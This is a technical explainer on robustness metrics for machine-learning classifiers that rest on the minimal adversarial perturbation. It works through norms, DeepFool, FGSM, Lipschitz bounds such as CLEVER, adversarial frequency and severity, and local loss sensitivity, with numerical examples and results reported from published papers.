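# Robustness metrics based on the minimal adversarial perturbation: empirical robustness (ER), local loss sensitivity and CLEVER

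## What a minimal adversarial perturbation is

A minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to an input, measured by a stated distance, that changes a model's decision. Researchers use its size as a measure of robustness. For example, the larger the change needed to turn a photograph's label from "cat" to "dog", the more robust the classifier is at that photograph. Three measures build on this idea, or are at least usually interpreted in terms of it: empirical robustness (ER), local loss sensitivity (LLS) and CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). All three arose in image classification, but people have since applied them to network traffic, malware and tabular data, where some of their assumptions fail.

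Attacks on learned classifiers came before the requirement that the change be small. In *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) date the first work on fooling these classifiers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters by altering the body of the e-mail. Early attacks could even rewrite every character of the message. Research began to focus on small changes only around 2014, when surprisingly slight ones were found to make neural networks fail. Serban and colleagues caution that a large change that gets past the classifier damages security as much as a small one, which matters a good deal outside images.

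### Decisions, margins and norms

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest one. In a neural network, the logits are the inputs to the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The margin of the predicted class c over another class j at input x is f_c(x) − f_j(x), where f_c(x) and f_j(x) are the logits of the two classes. The prediction stays c as long as this margin is positive for every other class j. The decision boundary is the set of points where the top two classes tie.

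Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, define the minimal adversarial perturbation as the change δ of smallest norm for which the logit of some class other than c is at least as high as f_c(x + δ), with x + δ still inside a set C of valid inputs. For images C is simple (every pixel value lies between 0 and 1), but for a program or a network flow it is much harder to specify. Croce and Hein take c to be the true class of a correctly classified input. Other definitions use the predicted class, which makes a difference only for inputs the model already misclassifies. With the true class, such an input either gets distance zero or is excluded, which changes any average over a dataset.

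A detector, such as a malware scanner, computes a single score s(x) and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold t. Its margin is s(x) − t, and the minimal adversarial perturbation of an input that raises the alarm is the smallest change that lowers the score to t. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) uses this setup for the two-class problem, where the sign of a score determines the class and the perturbation moves an input from the positive region into the negative one. The same setup applies to a two-class network, with the difference of its logits as the score.

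Which perturbation is smallest depends on the norm used to measure it. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, L2 is the straight-line length of the perturbation, and L-infinity is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. For example, the vector (3, 4) has size 7 in L1, 5 in L2 and 4 in L-infinity. Papers on adversarial examples also use L0, the number of coordinates that change, which is not strictly a norm.

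### A linear example

Take a detector with two features a and b, and let f(x) = 3a + 4b − 5 be its score minus its threshold. At the point (3, 4) the margin is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The boundary is the line 3a + 4b = 5, and its distance from the point depends on the norm:

| Norm of the change | Cheapest change to (a, b) | Point reached | Norm of the weights (3, 4) to divide by | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
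| L2 | (−2.4, −3.2) | (0.6, 0.8) | L2: 5 | 20/5 = 4 |
| L-infinity | (−20/7, −20/7) | (1/7, 8/7) | L1: 7 | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 |
| L1 | (0, −5) | (3, −1) | L-infinity: 4 | 20/4 = 5 |

The divisor changes because each norm limits the attacker differently. A change δ alters the score by w·δ, where w = (3, 4) holds the weights, and the attacker needs a drop of 20. Under L-infinity, a change of size 1 can move both features by a full unit, which lowers the score by up to 3 + 4 = 7. Under L1, the changes to the two features can total only one unit, so the largest drop is 4, which comes from changing only b, the feature with the heavier weight. Under L2, the largest drop is 5, which comes from a change in the direction opposite to w. The largest drop that a change of size 1 can cause is the *dual norm* of the weights. L1 and L-infinity are dual to each other, and L2 is its own dual.

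For any ℓ_p norm, Hölder's inequality gives |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some direction of δ attains equality. To reach the boundary, δ must satisfy |w·δ| = |f(x)|, so the distance is |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q, the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves this as a lemma for two-class linear classifiers, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the quotient a normalised margin. A perturbation of exactly this size only produces a tie, and a slightly larger one in the same direction flips the decision.

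Normalising the margin matters because scaling the score changes the margin without moving the boundary. Multiplying the score by 10 raises the margin to 200, but it also makes the weights ten times larger, so the L2 distance is still 4. A large margin alone is therefore not evidence of robustness.

Distances in different norms also can't be compared directly. With 100 features of weight 1 each and a margin of 20, the distance is 0.2 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 20 in L1. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar spread for a small network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where the same attack found changes averaging 0.063 in L-infinity and 7.551 in L1.

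The smallest L1 change in the table sets b to −1, which would be impossible if b were a count. Requiring b to be at least zero would raise the minimal L1 distance from 5 to 16/3.

With more than two classes, the calculation is repeated for each other class, and the smallest result is the minimal distance. The nearest class need not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, a class whose score is lower by 2, with a weight difference of dual norm 1, is at distance 2, while a class whose score is lower by 3, with a weight difference of dual norm 6, is at distance 0.5. For a neural network, the gradient, which is the vector of a score's rates of change along each input coordinate, replaces the weights. Croce and Hein's attack and the older DeepFool both apply the same quotient to the gradients at the current point and recompute it as they move. The quotient is then exact only if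 the network is linear all the way to the boundary.

### Why networks resist an exact answer

Many networks use the ReLU, a unit that passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. Among the inputs that produce a given pattern of on and off ReLUs, the network is linear, so the closest adversarial point under L1 or L-infinity can be found quickly with a linear programme. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 patterns, about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to solve one by one. *FormuEvo* (2026) formulates the whole problem for the L1 norm as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation in which some variables may only be 0 or 1, with one such variable for every ReLU.

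Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A proposed answer is easy to check, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to find one in reasonable time as networks grow. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, restates the usual argument that checking is easy because, given a guess of the on-off pattern and the constraint that fails, it only requires solving a linear programme.

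Later work has closed several possible ways out:

- Making the network narrow does not help. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network outputs zero anywhere is NP-complete even with a single input between 0 and 1 and layers only four units wide.
- Settling for an approximation does not help either, at least in L1. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true distance, where n is the number of neurons, unless P = NP.
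- Random noise on the weights leaves the problem hard. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves this for networks with one hidden layer, under a standard complexity assumption.

These are all worst-case results, and Soltanalian says that his theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard. Tests of exact solvers on trained networks give better evidence. Carlini and colleagues ran the Reluplex solver on a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, using 90 pairs of an image and a wrong label. The solver finished 38 of the 90 searches in L-infinity and 6 in L1. Solvers have improved considerably since then, but evaluators still can't count on computing an exact distance for a large network at every point of a test set.

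### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Most evaluations therefore run an attack, an algorithm that searches for a change that flips the decision. The size of any such change is an upper bound on the size of the minimal perturbation, because the smallest change cannot be larger than one that already works. The bound may be loose. In the linear example, an attack that only changes a would need to lower it by 20/3, or about 6.67, while the true L2 distance is 4. If an attack finds no change that flips the decision, it gives no bound, and a small one may still exist.

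Carlini and colleagues knew the true minimum for some inputs, so they could measure how much an attack overestimates it. In the L-infinity searches that finished, the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong iterative method, came within about 12% of the true minimum on average. In many individual cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, because gradient descent settles in a local minimum and the attack had sometimes started in the wrong direction. The average is fairly reassuring, but it comes from a strong attack on a very small network and is little guide to weaker attacks or bigger models. Croce and Hein found that attacks sometimes overestimate the distance drastically.

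The error always makes the model look more robust than it is. If attack distances are larger for model A than for model B, A may be more robust, or the attack may work less well on A.

A lower bound on the minimal distance is a radius within which no perturbation changes the decision, so it also holds against attacks that haven't been invented yet. If an attack succeeds at distance 4 and a proof rules out everything below 3, the true distance lies between 3 and 4. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) classes formal verification as a source of lower bounds and adversarial testing as a source of upper bounds. Lower bounds can take far less computation than the exact distance. On small networks, Weng and colleagues computed certified lower bounds that were a third to a half of the exact distance, more than 10,000 times faster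 than Reluplex.

### A safe distance from the Lipschitz constant

One way to get a lower bound is to generalise the linear example, where the score could fall by at most ‖w‖_q per unit of change in the input. The slope of a curved function varies, so the bound uses the steepest slope within a given neighbourhood, which is measured by the local Lipschitz constant. For a function g on the ball of radius R around x, this constant is the smallest number L for which |g(y) − g(z)| ≤ L‖y − z‖_p at all points y and z in the ball. If g is smooth, L equals the largest dual norm of its gradient in the ball.

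Let g be the margin f_c − f_j, or a detector's score minus its threshold. Then two lines suffice:

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖_p for every change with ‖δ‖_p ≤ R,

so g(x + δ) stays positive whenever ‖δ‖_p is below both g(x)/L and R.

Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant thus gives a safe distance, capped at the radius of the ball. If there are several rival classes, the safe distance is the smallest quotient. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) bases the CLEVER score on a theorem of this form and extends the theorem to ReLU networks. The Lipschitz constant has to be that of the score rather than the label because, as *The Price of Robustness* (2026) points out, the label jumps from one value to another, and a function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant.

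For a linear score, L is ‖w‖_q and the safe distance equals the true one. For other scores, the safe distance can be much smaller than the true one. Suppose a margin in one dimension follows g(x) = x up to x = 5 and climbs with slope 10 after that, and the input is at 4. The boundary is at 0, so the true distance is 4. A ball of radius 4 includes part of the steep section, which gives L = 10 and a safe distance of 0.4, even though the steep section is on the side away from the boundary. A ball of radius 1 avoids the steep section, but then the bound guarantees nothing beyond a distance of 1. Underestimating L is worse than overestimating it, because the quotient is then too large and guarantees nothing.

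### Distance or accuracy under a budget

Most published evaluations fix a budget ε, let an attack make changes up to that size, and report the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, object that this discards information. If one model withstood changes up to just below the budget on every input and another had no robustness at all, both would score 0%, even though their minimal adversarial perturbations differ in size.

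Among correctly classified inputs, accuracy under a perturbation budget ε is also the share whose distance exceeds ε, so, as Croce and Hein note, a single run of a minimal-distance attack gives the accuracy for every budget. This is a reason to report the whole set of distances, but a weaker reason to report their mean, as papers usually do. If one model has distance 0.1 on nine inputs and 10 on the tenth, and another has distance 1 on all ten, their means are 1.09 and 1.00, which slightly favours the first. But a budget of 0.5 is enough to change the first model's decision on nine of the ten inputs and the second model's on none.

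ER, LLS and CLEVER each summarise a model's behaviour around its inputs as a number. ER runs a chosen attack and averages the sizes of the successful perturbations, each divided by the size of its input. LLS averages the norm of the loss gradient over the data points. The loss is the quantity that training minimises, and it grows as a prediction departs from its label. CLEVER samples gradients in a ball around an input, estimates the local Lipschitz constant from the largest of them, and divides the margin by that estimate to approximate a lower bound on the size of the minimal perturbation.

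## Measuring the distance with an attack, 2013 to 2016

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and also reported how large their perturbations were. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r with the smallest L2 norm that makes the network output l while every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised

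c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method. The first term penalises large changes and the second penalises outputs other than l. The constant c sets the balance between the two, and they searched for a value that gave a small change that still worked. With a convex loss, which has no misleading local minima, this would find the true minimum. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the result is only an upper bound.

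Their measure, average distortion, is the root-mean-square change per pixel, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n), averaged over the images. An MNIST digit has n = 784 pixels, so its distortion is the L2 norm of the change divided by 28. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units each had an average of 0.058, which is an L2 norm of about 1.6. Three linear classifiers, trained with increasingly strong penalties on large weights, had averages of 0.062, 0.1 and 0.14 and test errors of 7.4%, 9.4% and 20%. The classifier that was hardest to fool was also the least accurate, so a distortion figure is hard to interpret without the accuracy.

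Random noise did far less harm than these perturbations. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice the adversarial distortion, caused no errors in the 100-unit network, and noise of 0.3 produced an error rate of only 5%. On AlexNet, a much larger network that classifies ImageNet photographs, the average adversarial distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or less than two brightness levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

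### One step with FGSM

L-BFGS is slow because it has to solve many optimisation problems for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

where J is the training loss, θ the model's parameters and y the label. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each coordinate, and moves every pixel up or down by ε. If the loss were linear, no other change with an L-infinity norm of ε would raise it more, as in the linear example. The effect also grows with the size of the input. With n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, a linear score shifts by εmn, although no pixel moves by more than ε.

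The FGSM step is the worst possible one for logistic regression and an approximation of it for deep networks. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it produced error rates of 99.9% for a shallow softmax classifier and 89.4% for a deeper maxout network. These are error rates at a fixed perturbation size rather than distances, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find minimal perturbations.

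FGSM overestimates the distance to the decision boundary because it moves every pixel by the full ε, even when a much smaller change would have been enough. At ε = 0.25, the L2 norm of the change to an MNIST digit can reach 0.25 × 28 = 7, compared with 1.6 for L-BFGS on a different small network. An evaluator can search for the smallest ε that works on each image, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that this only explores the line set by the sign of the gradient at the starting point. If the gradient changes direction along that line, the nearest boundary may lie in another direction.

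The sign direction is also a poor choice when distance is measured in L2. If a linear score has a margin of 20, a weight of 10 on one feature and weights of 0.1 on 99 others, FGSM needs ε ≈ 1.005 and moves all 100 features, which gives an L2 norm of about 10. The shortest L2 change is almost entirely in the feature with weight 10 and has a norm of 1.99.

### DeepFool step by step

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, set out to estimate the minimal perturbation itself, using the L2 norm and the predicted label. For a two-class model that decides by the sign of a score f, their algorithm works as follows:

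1. Compute the score and its gradient at the current point xᵢ. Together they give a linear approximation of the model.
2. Move to the nearest point where that approximation is zero: xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂².
3. Repeat until f changes sign.
4. Add up the steps and multiply the total by 1.02.

The length of each step is the normalised margin at the current point. The factor in the last step adds a small overshoot because the points often converge to the boundary without crossing it.

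For example, let f(a, b) = a² + 4b − 4 and start at (2, 1), where f = 4. The gradient is (2a, 4) = (4, 4), with a squared norm of 32. The first step is −(4/32)(4, 4) = (−0.5, −0.5), which leads to (1.5, 0.5). There f is 0.25, so the label has not changed. The gradient is now (3, 4), and the second step, (−0.03, −0.04), leads to (1.47, 0.46), where f is only 0.0009. Further steps barely move the point. None of them can cross the boundary, because this f curves upwards and always lies on or above its linear approximations, so the overshoot is needed to take the point across.

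The total change before the overshoot is (−0.53, −0.54), which has a length of 0.757, and the overshoot increases the length to 0.772. The true distance, found for this curve by solving a cubic equation, is 0.750, so DeepFool's estimate is just under 3% too high. Most of the excess comes from the overshoot. The rest arises because the first step, which covers most of the distance, follows the gradient at the starting point, which isn't quite perpendicular to the boundary at its nearest point.

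With more than two classes, the algorithm compares the predicted class c with every other class k. At the current point it computes f′ₖ = fₖ(xᵢ) − f_c(xᵢ) and w′ₖ = ∇fₖ(xᵢ) − ∇f_c(xᵢ). It picks the class l with the smallest |f′ₗ| / ‖w′ₗ‖₂, whose linearised boundary is nearest, and moves by

rᵢ = (|f′ₗ| / ‖w′ₗ‖₂²) w′ₗ.

It then linearises again, and the nearest class may change at the next step. For L-infinity, the quotient uses the L1 norm of w′ₗ and the step becomes (|f′ₗ| / ‖w′ₗ‖₁) sign(w′ₗ). This resembles an FGSM step, but its size depends on the margin instead of a preset ε.

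Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the two-class version is a form of Newton's method for finding zeros. In their experiments it usually took fewer than three iterations. They also say that the method is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation.

### Dividing by the size of the input

To compare classifiers, they average the relative size of the perturbation over the whole test set D:

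ρ̂_adv(f) = (1/|D|) Σ_{x∈D} ‖r̂(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂,

where r̂(x) is the perturbation that DeepFool finds for x. This is the measure that software libraries later adopted, with changes, as empirical robustness; their version averages over successful attacks only. The original sum covers misclassified images too, because it asks for a change to the predicted label and not to the correct one. This matters for a network such as CaffeNet, which got 42.6% of the ImageNet images wrong: for some of them, the perturbation may well have corrected the label.

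Dividing by ‖x‖₂ has three advantages for images. The ratio is the same whether brightness is stored from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1, because the scale cancels. Division also adjusts for image size. L2 norms grow with the number of pixels, so an undivided norm would make a large photograph look more robust than a small one with the same change per pixel. The ratio is also easy to interpret, since 0.01 means the norm of the change is one hundredth of the image's norm. These advantages depend on the pixels sharing a unit and a meaningful zero (black), and on few images being nearly black all over, since a tiny ‖x‖₂ would inflate the ratio. Even for ordinary images, the same change counts for twice as much in an image with half the norm.

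The paper reported these averages for six networks, where CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour images in ten classes:

| Network and dataset | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – |
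| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – |

DeepFool's estimate of the change needed to fool GoogLeNet was about 1/500 of the image's L2 norm. FGSM's estimate for LeNet on MNIST was as large as the image's norm. DeepFool's average estimates were slightly smaller than those of L-BFGS, and it was much faster, taking 110 milliseconds per image for LeNet on MNIST compared with more than four seconds for L-BFGS.

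The comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave it one ε per dataset, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of the images. Even a perfect attack would score badly under this rule, because the hard images near the 90% mark would determine the size of every perturbation. Using the L2 norm also puts FGSM at a disadvantage. When the researchers measured both attacks in L-infinity on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, FGSM's figures were only 1.9 to 3 times DeepFool's, compared with 3.5 to 5 times in L2.

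Their better argument for an accurate attack is an experiment in which the two methods gave conflicting results on whether a model had improved. They trained the Network in Network model further on FGSM examples and tracked its robustness with both attacks. DeepFool showed that robustness fell after the first extra pass through the data. FGSM did not detect this drop, and it overestimated the overall effect of the training.

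### How far DeepFool is from the minimum

Later attacks found much smaller perturbations than DeepFool. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023), whose last author also co-wrote the original DeepFool paper, tested DeepFool on a wide residual network for CIFAR-10. DeepFool's perturbations had a median L2 norm of 0.26, compared with between 0.10 and 0.13 for five newer or more computationally demanding attacks and 0.09 for the paper's own attack. On a standard ImageNet network, the medians were 0.31 for DeepFool and 0.09 for the paper's attack. Going by the medians, DeepFool's perturbations were at least twice as large as necessary on both networks.

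They trace the excess to two causes. First, DeepFool stops at any misclassified point, even one well past the boundary. On a CIFAR-10 network, they could typically shrink its perturbations by about 10% before many of the perturbations stopped causing misclassification. Second, the direction is often wrong. A minimal L2 perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so the cosine of its angle with the gradient there should be 1. DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.89 on LeNet, but only 0.14 and 0.21 on two larger networks. If this pattern also holds for the networks of 2015, the figures for the LeNet models are closer to the true minimal distances than those for GoogLeNet.

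They correct this by running DeepFool until it reaches the boundary, projecting the total change onto the gradient there, and repeating. In the example above, one projection and one more DeepFool step would reduce the distance from 0.757 to 0.751, almost exactly the true value.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of attacks on images. An attack scores 100% if it always matches the smallest perturbation found by any of the attacks. On five CIFAR-10 models, DeepFool and FGSM were among the worst performers. In L-infinity, FGSM scored 62.9% and the Foolbox library's version of DeepFool scored 46.8%, the reverse of their order in 2015. A likely reason is that Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest budget at which each fixed-budget attack succeeds, instead of setting one ε for a whole dataset.

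An attack's results depend on its implementation as well as its algorithm. In L2, Foolbox's DeepFool succeeded on 98.6% of images and scored 40.6%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) succeeded on 84.9% and scored 32.3%. An average DeepFool distance is therefore not fully specified unless the evaluator names the implementation.

### Frequency and severity

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, replaced the single average with two numbers. Both depend on a limit ε, beyond which they consider adversarial examples irrelevant. Let ρ(f, x) be the size of the minimal perturbation of x in L-infinity. Then:

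- *Adversarial frequency* is the probability that ρ(f, x) ≤ ε. It measures how often a perturbation within the limit exists.
- *Adversarial severity* is the average of ρ(f, x) over only those inputs for which ρ(f, x) ≤ ε. It measures how small the perturbation is when one exists.

A more robust model has a lower frequency but, despite the name, a higher severity, because a low severity means that smaller changes suffice. Frequency is essentially one minus the accuracy under a perturbation budget. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important and use severity to separate models with similar frequencies. Wang and colleagues repeat this advice in their 2024 survey.

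The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has ten test inputs, the limit is 20 brightness levels, and extra training moves four of the inputs further from the boundary:

| | Distances | Frequency | Severity | Mean of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4, four at 16, five at 30 | 50% | 13.6 | 21.8 |
| After | 4, four at 25, five at 30 | 10% | 4 | 25.4 |

Frequency improves from 50% to 10%, while severity worsens from 13.6 to 4, even though no input became easier to attack. Severity worsens because the four inputs that improved left the group over which it is averaged, and the worst one remained. A drop in severity alone is therefore not evidence that a model became weaker on any input.

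The mean over all ten inputs avoids this problem, although a few very large distances can dominate it. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) uses the name "adversarial severity" for the mean over all inputs, so readers have to check which definition a paper follows.

Computing either number requires the distance ρ. Bastani and colleagues approximate it by searching only the region around x where every ReLU keeps the on or off state it has at x. A linear programme finds the closest point in that region where the class ranked second at x scores as high as the class ranked first. A closer adversarial example may exist outside the region or in another class, so the estimated distance can only be too large and the estimated frequency can only be too small. The estimated severity can be wrong in either direction, because a weak attack overestimates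 the distances it finds, which raises the average, but also misses inputs whose distance is close to the limit, which lowers it.

On a LeNet for MNIST with a limit of 20 levels out of 255, their search found adversarial examples for 7.15% of the test images, and L-BFGS found them for 1.32%. FGSM with ε = 20 found one among the 10,000 images. FGSM also cannot measure severity, because all of its perturbations have size 20. L-BFGS missed most of the vulnerable images, but it gave a severity of 11.9, slightly worse than the 12.4 from their search.

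They then trained LeNet further on adversarial examples, in two rounds. One copy learned from examples found by L-BFGS and another from examples found by their own search:

| Network | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by their search | Severity by their search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 1.32% | 7.15% | 12.4 |
| Trained on L-BFGS examples | 0.99% | 6.97% | 12.4 |
| Trained on their own examples | 1.12% | 5.03% | 11.7 |

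The last row is a real case of frequency improving while severity worsens. The second row shows a more serious problem for any measure based on an attack. Training on L-BFGS examples reduced the number of vulnerable images by a quarter when measured with L-BFGS, but hardly at all when measured with the other search. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to the L-BFGS examples.

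The same objection applies to a result in the DeepFool paper. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that training on DeepFool examples raised the robustness of their MNIST networks by 50% and of Network in Network by about 40%, but they also used DeepFool to measure these gains. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, shows the problem even more clearly. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then built new attacks that succeeded on every image they tried.

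## Local loss sensitivity, 2017

Local loss sensitivity (LLS) does not depend on the strength of any attack, and it requires only one gradient computation per input. Software documentation attributes it to a 2017 paper on memorisation, but that paper measured a different quantity.

### A study of memorisation

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) asked whether networks learn real data by memorising it. Earlier work had shown that networks can fit pure noise, which requires memorising much of it. Arpit and colleagues therefore trained networks on real data and on random data and compared their behaviour.

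For the experiment on loss gradients, they used 1,000 MNIST digits, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, and a network with two layers of 16 units. They measured how much a small change to a training example x would alter the model's loss later in training:

g = ‖∂L_t / ∂x‖₁,

where L_t is the average loss after t updates of the weights. Changing x changes the update that uses x, which in turn changes all later updates. To compute the derivative, they treated the t updates as a single long calculation and applied backpropagation to all of it. They called the average of g over the training steps the example's loss-sensitivity. They reported the L1 norm and noted that L2 and L-infinity gave very similar results.

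Only some of the examples in real data had a high loss-sensitivity, compared with nearly all of those in random data. Real and random data still behaved differently when every example had its own class, which forced the network to identify each one individually. The researchers concluded that the measure responds to memorisation, and that networks probably don't memorise real data, or at least not in the way they memorise noise. A high value therefore means that the trained model depends heavily on one example, but it does not show whether a small change to a test image would fool the model.

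Arpit and colleagues used a separate measure, the critical sample ratio, to study how close the decision boundary is. This is the share of data points that have a differently classified point within a fixed L-infinity distance. Their search for such points adds random noise to FGSM-like steps, because the gradient at a point can be zero even though the prediction changes sharply nearby. The same problem affects any measure that uses only the gradient at the data point.

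### The version in the toolbox

Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, cite the memorisation study but define loss sensitivity as

LS = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓL(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖₂,

the mean L2 norm of the finished model's loss gradient at n labelled inputs. They interpret a smaller value as a sign of a smoother model. The two quantities have little in common beyond the name:

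| | Arpit and colleagues | Nicolae and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input that changes | A training example, while the model is learning | Any labelled input, after training |
| Loss that responds | The model's average loss later in training | The loss at the same input |
| Norm | L1 | L2 |
| Average taken over | Training steps, for each example | Data points |
| Meaning of a high value | The model depends on the example | The model is not smooth |

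Nicolae and colleagues present their measure as an estimate of a Lipschitz constant, the largest rate of change in a region. The measure is an average over separate points, so it can miss steep parts between them. It can underestimate the constant but not overestimate it, and therefore tends to make a model look smoother than it is.

Their paper also describes the measure as based on the gradients of the logits, while the formula uses the gradient of the loss. The documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics* module adds a third description, "gradients of the prediction". The difference matters because the loss gradient also depends on how confident the model is. For the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_k is the probability the model gives to class k and y is the correct class, the gradient works out as

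∇ₓL = Σ_{k≠y} p_k (∇f_k − ∇f_y).

Each bracket is, apart from its sign, the gradient of a margin, on which the distance to the boundary depends. The loss gradient weights each bracket by the probability of the corresponding wrong class. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 99.9%, these weights sum to 0.001, and the sensitivity is at most a thousandth of the largest margin gradient. A confident model can therefore have very steep margins and still get a low sensitivity score.

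The abbreviation LLS isn't well established either. Nicolae and colleagues write LS, and the toolbox's documentation uses the full name, "local loss sensitivity". *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses the same quantity, the expected L2 norm of the loss gradient over the data, under the name Average Gradient Norm. A search for results on LLS therefore needs to include all of these names.

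### From the gradient to a change in loss

The gradient does have a direct connection to attacks. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x. For a small change δ, a first-order approximation gives

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ.

*From Approximation to Emergence* states as a proposition that an input change of size ε in the ℓ_p norm can raise the loss by about ε‖g‖_q, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and ‖·‖_q is the dual norm. The gradient plays the same role here as the weights in a linear score.

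The toolbox uses the L2 norm of the gradient, so it measures sensitivity to L2 changes. Sensitivity to an L-infinity attack depends on the L1 norm of the gradient, and the two norms can differ greatly for large inputs. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) concludes that vulnerability grows as √n, where n is the number of inputs, rather than linearly as Goodfellow and colleagues predicted, because typical weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n. For a linear score whose n weights all equal 1/√n, the L2 norm of the gradient is 1 for every n, while the L1 norm is √n, which is 28 for an MNIST digit and about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. The same size of L-infinity change can therefore change the score about 14 times as much for the photograph, but the L2 norm is the same for both.

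To estimate how far an input must move before the decision changes, an evaluator needs to know how fast the loss rises and how much it has to rise. LLS is based on the gradient, so it gives only the rate, even with the right norm.

### The same boundary with different sensitivities

The linear score from the first section, f(a, b) = 3a + 4b − 5, makes this concrete. At the point (0.5, 1) the margin is 0.5, and the weights have an L2 norm of 5, so the distance to the boundary is 0.1. Suppose the point's correct class is the positive one. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−f)), and the norm of its gradient is

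‖w‖₂ / (1 + e^f) = 5 / (1 + e^0.5) ≈ 1.89.

Multiplying all the weights and the constant by 10 leaves the boundary where it was, but the sensitivity falls to 50 / (1 + e^5) ≈ 0.33. Other multipliers give other values:

| Multiplier | Margin | Norm of the margin gradient | Probability of the wrong class | Sensitivity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 49% | 0.24 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 38% | 1.89 | 0.1 |
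| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.7% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 500 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.1 |

As the multiplier grows, the sensitivity first rises because the score gets steeper, then falls because the model becomes so confident that the loss is nearly flat. The norm of the margin gradient only rises. When the multiplier goes from 1 to 10, the model becomes ten times less smooth by the toolbox paper's description, but nearly six times smoother by its formula. Only the margin divided by its gradient norm stays the same, at 0.1.

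In this linear model, a high sensitivity is more informative about distance than a low one. For a correctly classified point with margin m at distance d, the sensitivity is m / (d(1 + e^m)), which is at most about 0.28/d. A sensitivity of 1.89 therefore implies a distance of at most 0.15, while a sensitivity close to zero is compatible with any distance.

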